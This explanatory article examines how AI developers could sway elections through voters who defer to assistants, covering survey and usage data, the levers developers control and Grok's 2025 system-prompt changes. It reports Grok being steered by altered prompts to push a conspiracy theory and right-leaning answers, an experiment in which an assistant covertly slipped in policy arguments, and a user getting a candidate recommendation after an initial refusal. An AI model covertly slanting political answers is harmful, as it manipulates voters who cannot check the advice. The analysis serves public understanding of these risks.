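# Developer influence over electorates that defer to AI advice

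## What is the worry about voters who defer to AI?

AI assistants are general-purpose conversational systems such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Voters have begun to ask them what is on the ballot and sometimes how to vote. A few companies, the developers, train the models behind these assistants and set their behaviour. If enough voters followed the assistants' answers, those companies would hold political power without having been elected.

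For example, in the 2026 Los Angeles primary, Mia Taylor, a self-described liberal Democrat, had dozens of local contests on her ballot and little idea how to choose in them. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?*, which first ran in the New York Times, Taylor photographed the ballot and asked Claude, Anthropic's assistant, whom to vote for. Claude declined. Taylor then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and help with strategic voting options, and Claude linked to voter guides and described each race. For mayor, Taylor mainly wanted to stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican who for a while looked likely to reach the two-person runoff. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a City Council member. Bass and Raman advanced instead of Pratt, and Raman won in November. The article does not say whether Taylor took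 the advice.

A voter who consults an AI can receive facts, such as which races are on the ballot and who is standing. The AI can also compare the candidates, as Claude did when it gave Rikki Powers of Baltimore bullet points on each one, or go further and recommend someone. The voter may then follow that recommendation without examining it. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI persuasion, did check the recommendation he received. He uploaded an hourlong video of a school board forum, asked which candidates best matched his values, and used the answer to make his choices, but he also ran his picks by friends who knew local politics better.

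Deference here means adopting an adviser's conclusion because the adviser gave it, without weighing the reasons oneself. It is not always a mistake. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's account of the values it wants Claude to have, Askell and Carlsmith point out that people sensibly rely on doctors and encyclopedias whose claims they cannot verify. They add that the source must be reliable and that people's trust in it must depend on that reliability. One can at least imagine checking an adviser's record on medical diagnoses, but it is much less clear what a good record would look like for advice on whom to elect.

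### From advice to power

The worry is a chain of four claims:

1. Many voters consult few assistants.
2. They follow the answers.
3. The answers depend on choices the developers made.
4. Developers therefore gain power over election results.

Developer influence is the difference a developer's choices make to how people vote, whether or not the developer intends it. If the same voters, choosing among the same candidates, would vote the same way with an assistant that had different settings, the developer had no influence, however many of them asked the assistant for advice. The most extreme case is a relay, an electorate that passes on an adviser's output and adds little judgment of its own.

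The worry applies even if the AI's advice is accurate. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots recommend candidates and also get voting facts wrong. Those errors do their own harm, but correcting them would not remove the developer's influence over voters who defer to the AI. It might even increase that influence, because voters have better reason to follow an adviser that is usually right.

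Each claim in the chain can fail for a separate reason, though. Too few voters may consult AI, or their use may be spread across too many assistants. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites surveys in which 10 to 15 percent of Americans use chatbots to learn about elections, and those people do not all use the same one. Voters may also ask an assistant and then vote as they would have anyway. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins, suggests in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) that an assistant may pick out points that reinforce the way a voter already leans. In that case, the voter becomes more confident but votes the same way.

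The developer may also have had little influence on the answers. Taylor supplied the political side, the kind of source and the goal of stopping Pratt. If any competent adviser would have named Bass on those terms, Anthropic's choices did not change which name Taylor got, though they were the reason Taylor had to ask twice.

Finally, changing some votes may not change the result. In the 5 November count reported in *Raman Wins LA Mayor's Race; Bass Concedes, Promises Smooth Transition* (2026), Raman led by 47,253 votes out of about 874,000. To reverse that lead, an AI adviser would have had to switch about 23,600 people from Raman to Bass, or 2.7 percent of everyone counted. That is a lot of people for an assistant to sway in one city at today's level of use, but it would not be many if most of the city deferred to a single assistant.

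Long before AI, voters relied on the judgment of parties, newspapers, unions and friends, and the progressive guides Taylor asked for exist for that purpose. Search engines weren't neutral either, as the political persuasion researcher Morgan Wack notes in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). But AI advice seems to differ in two ways that matter. A progressive voter guide is openly partisan, while the large developers promise that their assistants don't take sides, so voters have less reason to discount the advice. A single set of choices also shapes a very large number of conversations, whereas a friend's bad advice usually reaches few people. Askell and Carlsmith similarly note that because Claude operates at scale, its errors can repeat across conversations and become harder to correct.

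### Why voters want a shortcut

The economist Anthony Downs explained in 1957 why voters have little selfish reason to learn about candidates. Learning takes time, and one vote almost never decides an election. Political scientists call the result rational ignorance. Suppose, for example, that the better candidate would be worth 10,000 dollars to a voter over a term, and that the voter has a one in 100,000 chance of casting the deciding ballot. Research that changed the voter's choice from the wrong candidate to the right one would then be worth ten cents.

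This cannot be the whole explanation, since by the same calculation most people shouldn't vote at all. People vote out of duty, among other reasons, but a sense of duty doesn't give them more time to research the ballot. Robert Siebelink, a California Democrat in the Philadelphia Inquirer article, faced 61 candidates for governor alone. With Claude's help, he filled out the whole ballot in under half an hour and called it the most informed voting he had ever done. Powers estimated that the research for his previous vote took about 20 hours, compared with one hour this time.

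Making information easier to get should be good for democracy. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, argue that poorly informed voters more often pick parties they disagree with, and that an assistant could spare them the work of learning where each party stands. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia, says in the Inquirer piece that one has to consider the alternative, since most voters will not spend hours in a county clerk's office.

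The rational ignorance that leads voters to rely on an assistant also discourages them from checking it. If an extra hour of research is not worth a voter's while, neither is an hour spent verifying the assistant's summary. Some people check anyway, as Powers did by opening some of the links before relying on them. But many can be expected not to, and those with the least political knowledge are the least equipped to notice a slanted answer.

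### From questionnaires to conversations

Well before ChatGPT, voters could use voting advice applications, websites that match a voter's answers to a policy questionnaire with the positions of parties or candidates. The Dutch StemWijzer, online since 1998, ranks parties by how closely they agree with the user on 30 statements. People consulted it 7.8 million times for the 2021 general election.

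Germany's Wahl-O-Mat works similarly, and Atkinson and Saproza describe its method as a sort of salience-weighted proximity model. For each issue, such a model multiplies the distance between the voter's position and the party's by how much the issue matters to the voter, then adds up the results. The party with the smallest total ranks first.

In a made-up example, a voter stands at 8 on a scale from 1 to 11 on immigration, which matters a great deal to them (weight 5), and at 3 on climate, which matters little (weight 1). Party A stands at 7 on immigration and 9 on climate, and Party B at 4 and 3.

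| | Immigration | Climate | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A, weighted | 5 × 1 = 5 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 11 |
| Party B, weighted | 5 × 4 = 20 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 20 |
| Party A, unweighted | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Party B, unweighted | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The site recommends A with the weights and B without them, so the designer's rule changes the recommendation even though the voter's opinions stay the same. *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, a 2026 survey of the field, describes this effect in real data from the Swiss platform Smartvote, where seemingly small choices about questions, weights and the measure of distance substantially changed the recommendations. The people who build these sites therefore also have influence, but it is limited because they nearly always publish the method and an outsider can redo the calculation.

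Voters can't check an AI assistant's answer by redoing a calculation. Developers first train the underlying model on an enormous body of text to predict what is likely to come next, which gives it a great deal of information about parties and candidates. That information stops at a cutoff date, so the model by itself may have none about a candidate who entered the race last month.

The developer then shapes the model's manner and values in post-training, for instance by rewarding some responses over others. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists traits the company has rewarded, including answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal.

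When a conversation begins, the model also receives a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the developer that users normally do not see. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) makes one public. It dates from September, some months after Taylor's conversation, and lets Claude decline to share opinions on contested political topics and instead give a fair overview of existing positions.

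The last stage is retrieval, in which the assistant fetches information from web pages or databases while it answers. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports tests in which two Claude models searched the web for 92 and 95 percent of questions about the midterms. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) explains that ChatGPT gets registration rules and polling places from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan group.

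The user's own words can also strongly affect the advice. Taylor got past a refusal by supplying a criterion, which does not seem unusual. In 2024 OpenAI worked to stop ChatGPT from recommending candidates even when users asked, yet Atkinson and Saproza found that the models they tried would usually recommend a party when pressed. They add that it is nearly impossible to trace how a developer's values affect any given recommendation. Voters cannot simply compare answers either, because two people may get different ones, as Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*.

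### Steering, accident and outsiders

A developer, or someone inside the company, could deliberately steer voters by instructing the assistant to secretly favour a candidate or a policy. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) simulates this in an experiment. Participants first spent a month using an assistant for weekly tasks such as planning trips. The researchers then had it slip in arguments for or against a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but only when the conversation turned to related subjects such as financial stability. They chose this policy partly because it is close to the industry's interests, as OpenAI's chief executive chairs a non-profit that has studied it. They reason that a developer is more likely to push a policy it has a stake in than to take sides on abortion.

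The steering had little effect. This is real evidence against one step in the argument, because it comes from repeated, ordinary use rather than a single persuasive chat. But the steering consisted of unrequested arguments about a policy, and a voter who asks whom to vote for and plans to follow the answer is in a different position.

Developers can influence voters without intending to. Velez expects current tools to favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find. Something like this happened to Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter whom NPR followed as he used ChatGPT. The assistant could describe Senator Shelley Moore Capito's record on immigration in some detail, but it had found less from her challenger, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and declined to guess at the rest. This was careful, but it left Johnson with a fuller picture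 of the incumbent. Good intentions do not rule out such effects, and Anthropic concedes that its system prompt is not a foolproof way to keep Claude even-handed.

Outsiders who try to manipulate an assistant are a separate problem. Campaign strategists have begun to publish more material online in formats that chatbots pick up more readily, such as bullet points, in the hope of more favourable answers. Foreign propagandists also want their stories to appear in those answers. In NPR's tests, chatbots debunked false narratives of this kind about three-quarters of the time. A developer can make such efforts easier or harder through the sources its assistant searches and the weight it gives them, and OpenAI refuses political advertising, which closes one paid route. But when an outsider succeeds, the votes shift to serve the outsider's goals, and the developer may have been manipulated as much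 as the voters.

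## How many voters ask AI how to vote, and do they follow the answer?

In the weeks before the 2026 midterms, 8 percent of American adults were using a chatbot to find information about the election, and most of them had asked about candidates or issues (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). The 8 percent figure comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults, which *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) dates to 12–18 October.

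Polls from earlier in the year produced bigger numbers, largely because their questions were different. The polling firm Change Research surveyed 1,892 registered voters online from 5 to 10 May. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 15 percent thought it very or somewhat likely they would turn to a chatbot for information about candidates, and 58 percent thought it very unlikely. Chatbots came far behind news articles (68 percent), friends, family or colleagues (62 percent) and social media (53 percent). The question was about plans, and the firm put it only to registered voters, who probably care more about elections than other adults do. The firm also recruited them through digital ads and text messages, which may favour people who are comfortable with new technology.

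Between 6 and 16 March, the survey company Verasight asked 1,000 adults whether they use chatbots to inform themselves about politics in general. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 56 percent said they never do. The other 44 percent sometimes do, which is more than five times Pew's figure for the elections. But the most common reasons were checking something they had seen or heard (24 percent) and learning about a current issue (23 percent), which people can do without an election in mind.

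Verasight also asked how comfortable people would be using a chatbot to help them decide which candidate to vote for in the midterms, which is its closest question to deference. 63 percent were uncomfortable, with 38 percent not at all comfortable and 25 percent not very comfortable. The other 37 percent were at least somewhat comfortable, several times the share who used a chatbot for any election information that autumn. Many people who don't ask an assistant about their ballot therefore seem to have no strong objection to doing so.

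De León, Votta and colleagues report a survey that asked 1,220 people in the Netherlands before the 2025 general election whether they were likely to use ChatGPT or a similar tool for advice on candidates, parties or election issues. One in ten said they were likely to, 13 percent said they might and 77 percent said it was unlikely. The researchers describe the first group as likely to ask for voting advice, but "advice on election issues" could also cover a request to explain a housing policy. They extrapolate to roughly 1.8 million citizens, but that is a tenth of the whole Dutch population, including children, and a tenth of the electorate would be closer to 1.3 million. They also point out that the true share could be higher than one in ten, because people tend to under-report behaviour they think others disapprove of.

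### Who asks

Age makes the clearest difference. In the Dutch survey, 17.2 percent of people aged 18 to 34 were likely to ask an AI, compared with 8.4 percent of those aged 35 to 54 and 5.9 percent of those 55 and over. Among American voters, Change Research found that 21 percent of those under 35 were likely to use a chatbot, compared with 8 percent of those over 65. Verasight's figures suggest that the middle-aged are not far behind the young, since 48 percent of adults aged 30 to 49 were comfortable using a chatbot to choose a candidate, compared with 22 percent of those 65 and older.

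Voters of color were more likely than white voters to plan on using a chatbot (21 percent versus 12 percent), and men were slightly more likely than women (17 percent versus 13 percent). Party made little difference. Voters who had not decided which party to support for Congress were less likely to plan on asking a chatbot (9 percent) than those backing Democrats (15 percent) or Republicans (17 percent). They were also less likely to use each of the other sources, so this seems to reflect low interest in politics rather than dislike of AI.

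Undecided voters ought to be the easiest for developers to sway, but if they mostly don't ask AI how to vote, an assistant's political audience consists largely of people who already know which party they want in Congress. Even so, a committed Democrat can be undecided about a judge or a school board, and many people seem to want help with these contests. Several voters told NPR that they rely on chatbots for races near the bottom of the ballot that get little news coverage.

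### What people type

Usage logs don't depend on people's memory and honesty, as surveys do, and Anthropic has published more usage data on this subject than most developers. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) draws on 250,000 conversations from a single week in early autumn. About 5.75 percent of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51 percent were specifically about elections or voting. Requests for Claude to say whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01 percent. That is at most about 25 conversations in the sample, so the figure is rough.

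Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, about 10 percent of US conversations on Claude's consumer app touched on politics and more than 5 percent were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the share in the earlier week. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood, but in judicial races and ballot measures they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or to decide for them.

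This fits the logic of rational ignorance. Voters in a race for governor have party labels and months of news to go on, but in many judicial races they have neither. A slanted answer is therefore hardest to notice in the contests voters most want help with. These contests also tend to attract fewer votes, so it takes fewer people to change the result.

*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, published in the political scientist Andrew Hall's newsletter Free Systems, analyzes data that Anthropic released covering April and May 2026. Politics accounted for about half a percent of US conversations and ranked 66th of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. Nearly half of the political conversations produced an explanation, and more than a fifth produced an analysis or summary. Only 3 percent ended in advice or a recommendation. Claude's habit of declining to pick a candidate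 could partly explain that low share, because the 3 percent measures what Claude produced. Anthropic's 0.01 percent measures what people asked for.

The same analysis uses the primary calendar to test whether elections lead people to turn to AI. Eight states held congressional primaries in May and had enough political conversations for Anthropic to report both April and May. Politics rose from about 0.4 percent of conversations in those states in April to 0.5 percent in May, but barely changed in 22 states with later primaries. Comparing the two groups gives an effect of about 0.1 percentage points, or 20 percent. Because eight states is a small sample, the analysis repeats the comparison for 210 topics. Only two rose more than politics did in the May-primary states. Conversations about personal finance and geopolitics showed no similar increase.

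The primaries seem to have caused the rise, and the true effect may be larger. People in those eight states were already searching Google for "primary election" more than usual in April, the baseline month, so the baseline probably includes some of the extra conversations.

Some older evidence on ChatGPT comes from *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026), which studied three public collections of conversations. The largest, WildChat, holds about 3.2 million conversations from 2023 to 2025 with people who used ChatGPT through a free public service and agreed to share what they typed. Political content appeared in 3.3 percent of them, defined broadly enough to include a question about how a benefit works or a complaint to a government agency. Elections and voting made up only 4.8 percent of those political conversations, or about 0.16 percent of the total. Across all three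 collections, nearly two-thirds of political messages sought information or an explanation, and 9.4 percent expressed an opinion or argued.

### Why the figures are so far apart

These sources give figures of 44 percent, 8 percent and 0.01 percent for political use of AI. The figures are mostly compatible because they count different things.

Definitions explain much of the gap between one log and another:

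| What the log counts | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|
| Claude, US, touches on politics or social issues, one week in autumn 2026 (Anthropic) | 5.75% |
| ChatGPT through WildChat, any contact with public affairs, 2023–2025 (Zu) | 3.3% |
| Claude, US, elections or voting, the same week in autumn 2026 (Anthropic) | 0.51% |
| Claude, US, mainly about politics or public records, April–May 2026 (*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*) | about 0.5% |
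| ChatGPT through WildChat, elections or voting, 2023–2025 (Zu) | 0.16% |
| Claude, US, asks whom or what to vote for, the same week in autumn 2026 (Anthropic) | about 0.01% |

The two Claude figures near half a percent measure different things, since one counts election conversations in the autumn and the other counts all conversations mainly about politics in the spring. The share also depends on how the conversations were collected. Zu found political content in 18.7 percent of ShareChat, a collection of conversations that users chose to make public. People presumably publish the conversations they find interesting, and Zu warns against generalizing from any of the three collections to all AI users.

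A bigger difference is that survey percentages are shares of people, while log percentages are shares of conversations. About half of American adults use chatbots, so Pew's 8 percent of adults is about 16 percent of chatbot users. Suppose 100 chatbot users each have 100 conversations in a month, and 16 of them each have three conversations about the election. That makes 48 election conversations out of 10,000, or 0.48 percent, which is very close to Anthropic's figure even though about one user in six has asked about the election. If a user asks whom to vote for in one conversation out of 10,000, then one of these 100 users has asked, which would be about one adult in 200.

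The number of conversations per person is invented, and Claude's users are not typical of everyone who uses AI. Their most common requests are about work and school, which lowers the political share of conversations. But the example shows that a tiny share of conversations can come from a much larger share of voters. It also suggests that, a few weeks before the midterms, only a small minority of the people who asked an assistant about the election asked it outright which way to vote.

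The share of conversations about elections is also a poor guide to growth. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024*, a summary of Anthropic's own review, reports that election-related activity made up just over 1 percent of all use in the weeks before the 2024 presidential election. That is about twice the share in the autumn of 2026, yet Anthropic says more people used Claude during the 2026 midterms than during any earlier US election. The 2024 figure covers business customers as well as the consumer app, and a presidential race attracts more interest than a midterm. More importantly, the share can fall even as the number of election conversations grows, if total use grows faster.

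People's plans may also differ from what they do. Change Research found in May that 15 percent planned to ask a chatbot, and Pew found in October that 8 percent had. The gap may mean that about half of those who planned to ask never did, or it may arise because the two polls covered different populations and Pew's ended more than two weeks before Election Day. The surge in Claude's logs suggests that some people asked only at the last minute. Dutch voters have long used voting advice applications this late, and de León and colleagues expect the same of chatbots.

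Many people also receive AI answers they never requested, because search engines now often place an AI-written summary above their results. In February 2026, 60 percent of US adults said they ever read these summaries, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026). *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77 percent now come across them at least sometimes. In the Change Research poll, 62 percent of voters expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates. It is unclear how many political searches produce a summary, so these figures can't be multiplied to estimate how many voters see AI summaries about candidates. Still, it is quite possible that more voters got AI-written information about candidates from a search page than from a chatbot. A developer could influence these voters by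 choosing which facts the summaries include, but the voters have not asked anyone to choose a candidate for them.

The audience could also grow quickly, because many people who don't yet ask chatbots about elections already use them to look up other things. About four in ten American adults use chatbots to search for information and 13 percent use them to get news, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026). *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* compares this to the early internet, when the share of voters who looked for political information online rose from 4 percent in 1996 to 18 percent in 2000 and 29 percent in 2004.

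### Whether voters follow the advice

None of these surveys or logs shows what share of voters who receive a recommendation from an assistant follow it, which is the biggest gap in the evidence on present-day influence. Pew and Change Research asked where people get information, not how they voted after getting a recommendation, and Anthropic's records end when the conversation does.

Even with access to people's ballots, it would be easy to overestimate the share of voters who follow AI advice. If an assistant recommends a candidate to 1,000 voters and 700 vote for that candidate, but 600 would have done so anyway, only 100 did so because of the advice. The overlap is likely to be large because users tell the assistant what they want, and a vote that matches advice based on the voter's own views is weak evidence of deference. Adam Johnson, the West Virginia voter, who called ChatGPT "kind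 of a people pleaser", told it that he usually votes Republican but not for candidates from the Make America Great Again movement.

Voters' attitudes toward AI offer limited and mixed evidence about whether they would follow its advice. Change Research asked voters whether AI tools or the candidates themselves give more accurate information about candidates. Fourteen percent chose AI, 36 percent chose the candidates, and another 36 percent said neither was accurate, which suggests that the electorate as a whole is not ready to defer to AI. But chatbot users are not a cross-section of the electorate, and the groups most likely to use chatbots also trusted them more. Among voters under 35, 31 percent rated AI as at least as accurate as the candidates.

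The closest evidence comes from voting advice applications, which have explicitly matched millions of people with parties over more than two decades. Simon Munzert and Sebastian Ramirez-Ruiz combined the existing studies in a 2021 meta-analysis. Overall, people who used these sites were more likely to report having voted, and more likely to report having changed their choice of party, than people who did not. The effects were much weaker in studies where researchers randomly chose whom to encourage to use a site.

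The difference matters because people who seek out a voting advice application are often interested in the election and unsure how to vote, so they are likely to turn out and to switch parties with or without a website. Comparing users with non-users therefore overstates the site's effect on both. Random assignment removes this problem, so the smaller effects are more believable. They suggest that most people treat a match as one consideration among several, or as confirmation of what they already thought.

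It is hard to say how far this applies to AI assistants. Most of the research concerns national elections with several parties, where voters know the main parties and may find two of them almost equally acceptable. An American choosing between a Democrat and a Republican for the Senate probably has a firmer preference and would be harder to sway. Someone voting on an unfamiliar judge seems likely to be easier to sway, since they have little other information.

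The form of the advice also differs. A voting advice application only shows a ranking, while an assistant can explain its answer and respond to objections. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* found that a single conversation of this kind can shift attitudes on universal basic income, but a change in survey answers may not change how people vote. My-side checks like those David Rand made with his friends would also weaken the effect, and nobody knows how common they are.

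An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would recruit undecided voters in a particular contest and give them all the same factual comparison of the two candidates. They would also randomly assign each voter to receive a recommendation for one candidate, a recommendation for the other, or no recommendation. Since every group would have the same facts, differences in how the groups later reported voting would show how many people followed the advice. But in a real judicial race with low turnout, the researchers might change who won.

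## How does a developer shape an assistant's political answers?

A developer can change which candidate an assistant favours without making any of its statements false. Suppose two candidates for mayor, Alvarez and Brandt, disagree about housing. Alvarez wants to cap rent increases at 3 percent a year and voted against a plan to allow 8,000 new homes. Brandt voted for the plan and opposes the cap. The city estimates that the cap would save a typical tenant 900 dollars a year. A voter asks three versions of the same assistant, "Which candidate is better on housing?"

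| Setting | Answer |
|---|---|
| The system prompt tells the assistant to describe both candidates and not to choose | Alvarez wants to cap rent increases at 3 percent a year, and Brandt wants to allow 8,000 new homes. It depends on which matters more to you. |
| The system prompt asks for a direct answer, and retrieval favours research on housing supply | Brandt, who voted to allow 8,000 new homes. Alvarez voted against them. |
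| Memory is on, and the user once mentioned paying rent | For you, probably Alvarez. The city estimates that the rent cap would save a typical tenant 900 dollars a year, and Brandt opposes it. |

A fact-checker would find no errors in any of the three answers, but the second leaves out the rent cap and the third leaves out the new homes. The first is more balanced, but it still covers only rents and construction, so a voter who cares most about homelessness learns nothing useful. A voter who defers to the assistant would vote for Brandt under the second setting and Alvarez under the third, although neither setting mentions a candidate.

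### The means of influence

Developers have at least seven ways to affect an assistant's political answers. They differ in how much outsiders can see and how quickly the developer can make a change (the times are approximate).

| Means | What outsiders can see | Time to change |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Very little | Months, usually with a new model |
| Post-training | Any principles the developer publishes, but rarely the examples and ratings | Days to months |
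| System prompt | The text, if the developer publishes it | Minutes |
| Retrieval | Links in the answer and announced licensing deals, but not how the system ranks sources | Hours for a ranking, months for a deal |
| Refusal rules | Individual refusals, but not always the rule | Minutes in a prompt, longer in training |
| Personalisation | Each user sees only their own answers | Minutes to switch on or off |
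| Placement | Anyone who uses the product can see it | Minutes in the developer's own product, months in someone else's |

Most chatbots are trained mainly on English-language text, typically from American sources, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). Such a model may well describe a Danish housing dispute in terms that fit American politics better. Stephanie Brandl, one of the researchers, explains that a chatbot can show bias through the arguments it emphasizes, without ever telling anyone to vote for a party.

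Post-training depends on the people or models that rate sample answers. If they prefer housing answers that discuss tenants first, the model will learn to discuss tenants first, even though that rule isn't written anywhere. Written principles such as Claude's constitution guide this process, but two people following the same instruction to be balanced can rate the same answer differently. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim et al., 2025) cites earlier research in which this kind of training introduced new political biases that depended on the supervisors' preferences.

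A system prompt works much faster. One added sentence can change millions of answers the same day.

When an assistant searches the web, its developer chooses the search engine, the sites to block or rank highly, and the publishers to pay. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, cite Google's contract with the Associated Press and OpenAI's collaboration with the news site Axios as reasons to worry about centralized information. They also asked Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, with and without web access, which presidential candidate voters trusted most on the economy. The version without access referred to an unnamed Democratic candidate, while the version with access named Kamala Harris. Within a few days in September 2024, the version with access sometimes answered that most voters preferred Harris on the economy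 and sometimes that voters were split.

Refusal rules can help one side even when they apply equally to everyone. Cen and colleagues asked models which candidate was the most "weak", "divisive" and so on. The models avoided choosing more often for "weak" and "incompetent" than for "divisive" and "popular", and they usually picked Donald Trump as the most divisive. All the candidates scored about the same on "weak", despite months of news about Joe Biden's age. The researchers suspect that developers had trained the models to avoid the subject, though they could not confirm it. If so, the rule protected every candidate from being called weak, but it helped Biden the most.

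Personalisation adds what an assistant has stored about the user to the material it answers from. The user may have forgotten mentioning it.

Placement affects how many voters see an answer. A search company can put an AI summary above its links, and a phone maker can decide which assistant opens when the user holds down a button. These choices can change abruptly. CyberScoop reports that in February 2026, Google's AI stopped writing summaries for election queries in private browsing mode and gave only links. This happened between two rounds of a study, so the researchers were measuring a different product the second time.

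Developers can also affect which subjects come up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, only a third of the users targeted for persuasion had seen any mention of universal basic income after five weeks. The researchers then added an economics story to the users' daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Three weeks later, the share had risen to 60 percent.

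### Grok in 2025

The best-documented political changes to an assistant involve Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI develops and runs on his social network, X. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction that kept Grok from naming Musk and Trump as leading sources of misinformation. xAI blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI and removed the instruction.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone altered Grok's system prompt on X. Grok then began answering unrelated questions with references to "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory that Musk had repeatedly promoted. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes a user who asked about a picture of a dog and got a long answer about killings of white farmers. When users complained that its replies were off-topic, Grok apologized but immediately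 returned to the subject of South Africa.

Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the New York Times, documented the pattern that day, and other news organizations confirmed it. *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reports that Grok told users it had been following instructions. A chatbot's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, because the model can invent one, but xAI confirmed that the prompt had changed.

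Late on 15 May, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke the company's internal policies, according to Gizmodo. xAI did not name the person responsible. It restored the old prompt and promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to stop individual employees from changing them without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. X appears to have deleted many of the replies.

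The altered prompt may have had a side effect. On 15 May, Grok's answers also cast doubt on whether the Nazis had killed six million Jews, and suggested that "mainstream" sources might have manipulated the number for political reasons. The Decoder attributes this to the prompt, which reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream narratives in general. By 21 May, Grok was using mainstream academic sources on both subjects.

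People caught the change within hours because Grok brought up South Africa in replies to pictures of dogs. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, each answer would have been on topic, and people could have taken far longer to notice. They might never notice an instruction to mention rent caps first in answers about housing.

xAI made further changes that summer, this time openly. A user complained in June that Grok had described right-wing violence as deadlier, which several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. According to PolitiFact, xAI updated the prompt over the July 4 weekend to tell Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Soon afterwards, Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage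 Foundation, a conservative think tank, as Fortune (2025) reported. It also praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and withdrew the politically incorrect instruction, but brought it back on 15 July.

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right* reports that the newspaper measured the effect of these old prompts by running Grok with each one and asking it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. With the prompt from 16 May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With a July prompt, it answered that the left had. By 11 July, more than half of its answers had moved to the right. A version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.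 Because that version differed in little else, its answers are strong evidence that the slant came mainly from the prompt.

Musk could also get a specific answer changed quickly. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning". WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that the answer became low fertility rates, a favourite concern of Musk's.

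Publishing the prompts made only some of this visible. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that a sentence xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts was missing from the prompts it had published. Willison attributes gaps like this to xAI updating the public copy by hand. xAI may also have changed more than the prompt. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt was the same. The Decoder suspects further training or some adjustment to the model's outputs. The xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for transparency about such methods as well.

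### How answers change over time and between users

Most of what is known about Grok comes from people who happened to notice something odd. Cen and colleagues, who worked mainly at MIT, instead monitored 12 models systematically during the 2024 presidential campaign. They wrote 573 questions in 22 versions each, 12,606 in all, and sent most of these to the models nearly every day from 23 July to 12 November. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* puts the total at over 16 million responses.

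To measure change, the researchers converted every response into a list of 384 numbers that roughly represents its meaning. They compared each list with the model's average response to that question using cosine distance, 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|), where u and v are the two lists. The distance is 0 if the lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are unrelated. It measures how much an answer changed, but not whether the change helped a candidate.

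Answers drifted, and on three dates several of them shifted abruptly and stayed that way. The shift on 2 October happened because OpenAI replaced one version of GPT-4o with another. The shifts on 3 and 24 September remain unexplained. The 3 September shift affected several Claude and GPT models at once. Two competitors are unlikely to have altered their models on the same day, so the researchers may have changed how they sent the questions.

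The changes in wording were mostly mild. On 23 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that its forecast of Harris's popularity reflected "a net unfavorable rating". A day later, it wrote of "the challenges she faces in public perception". This model had no web access, so news about Harris cannot explain the softer phrase.

The researchers also began some questions with a statement such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". These statements affected every model's answers to some extent. Gemini 1.0 Pro was the most sensitive overall and GPT-4 generally the least, while GPT-4o reacted most to party. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet explained the healthcare debate, it gave self-described Democrats and Republicans much the same facts but put their own party's priorities first. It opened with expanded access and affordability for a Democrat, and with less government involvement, lower costs and more consumer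 choice for a Republican.

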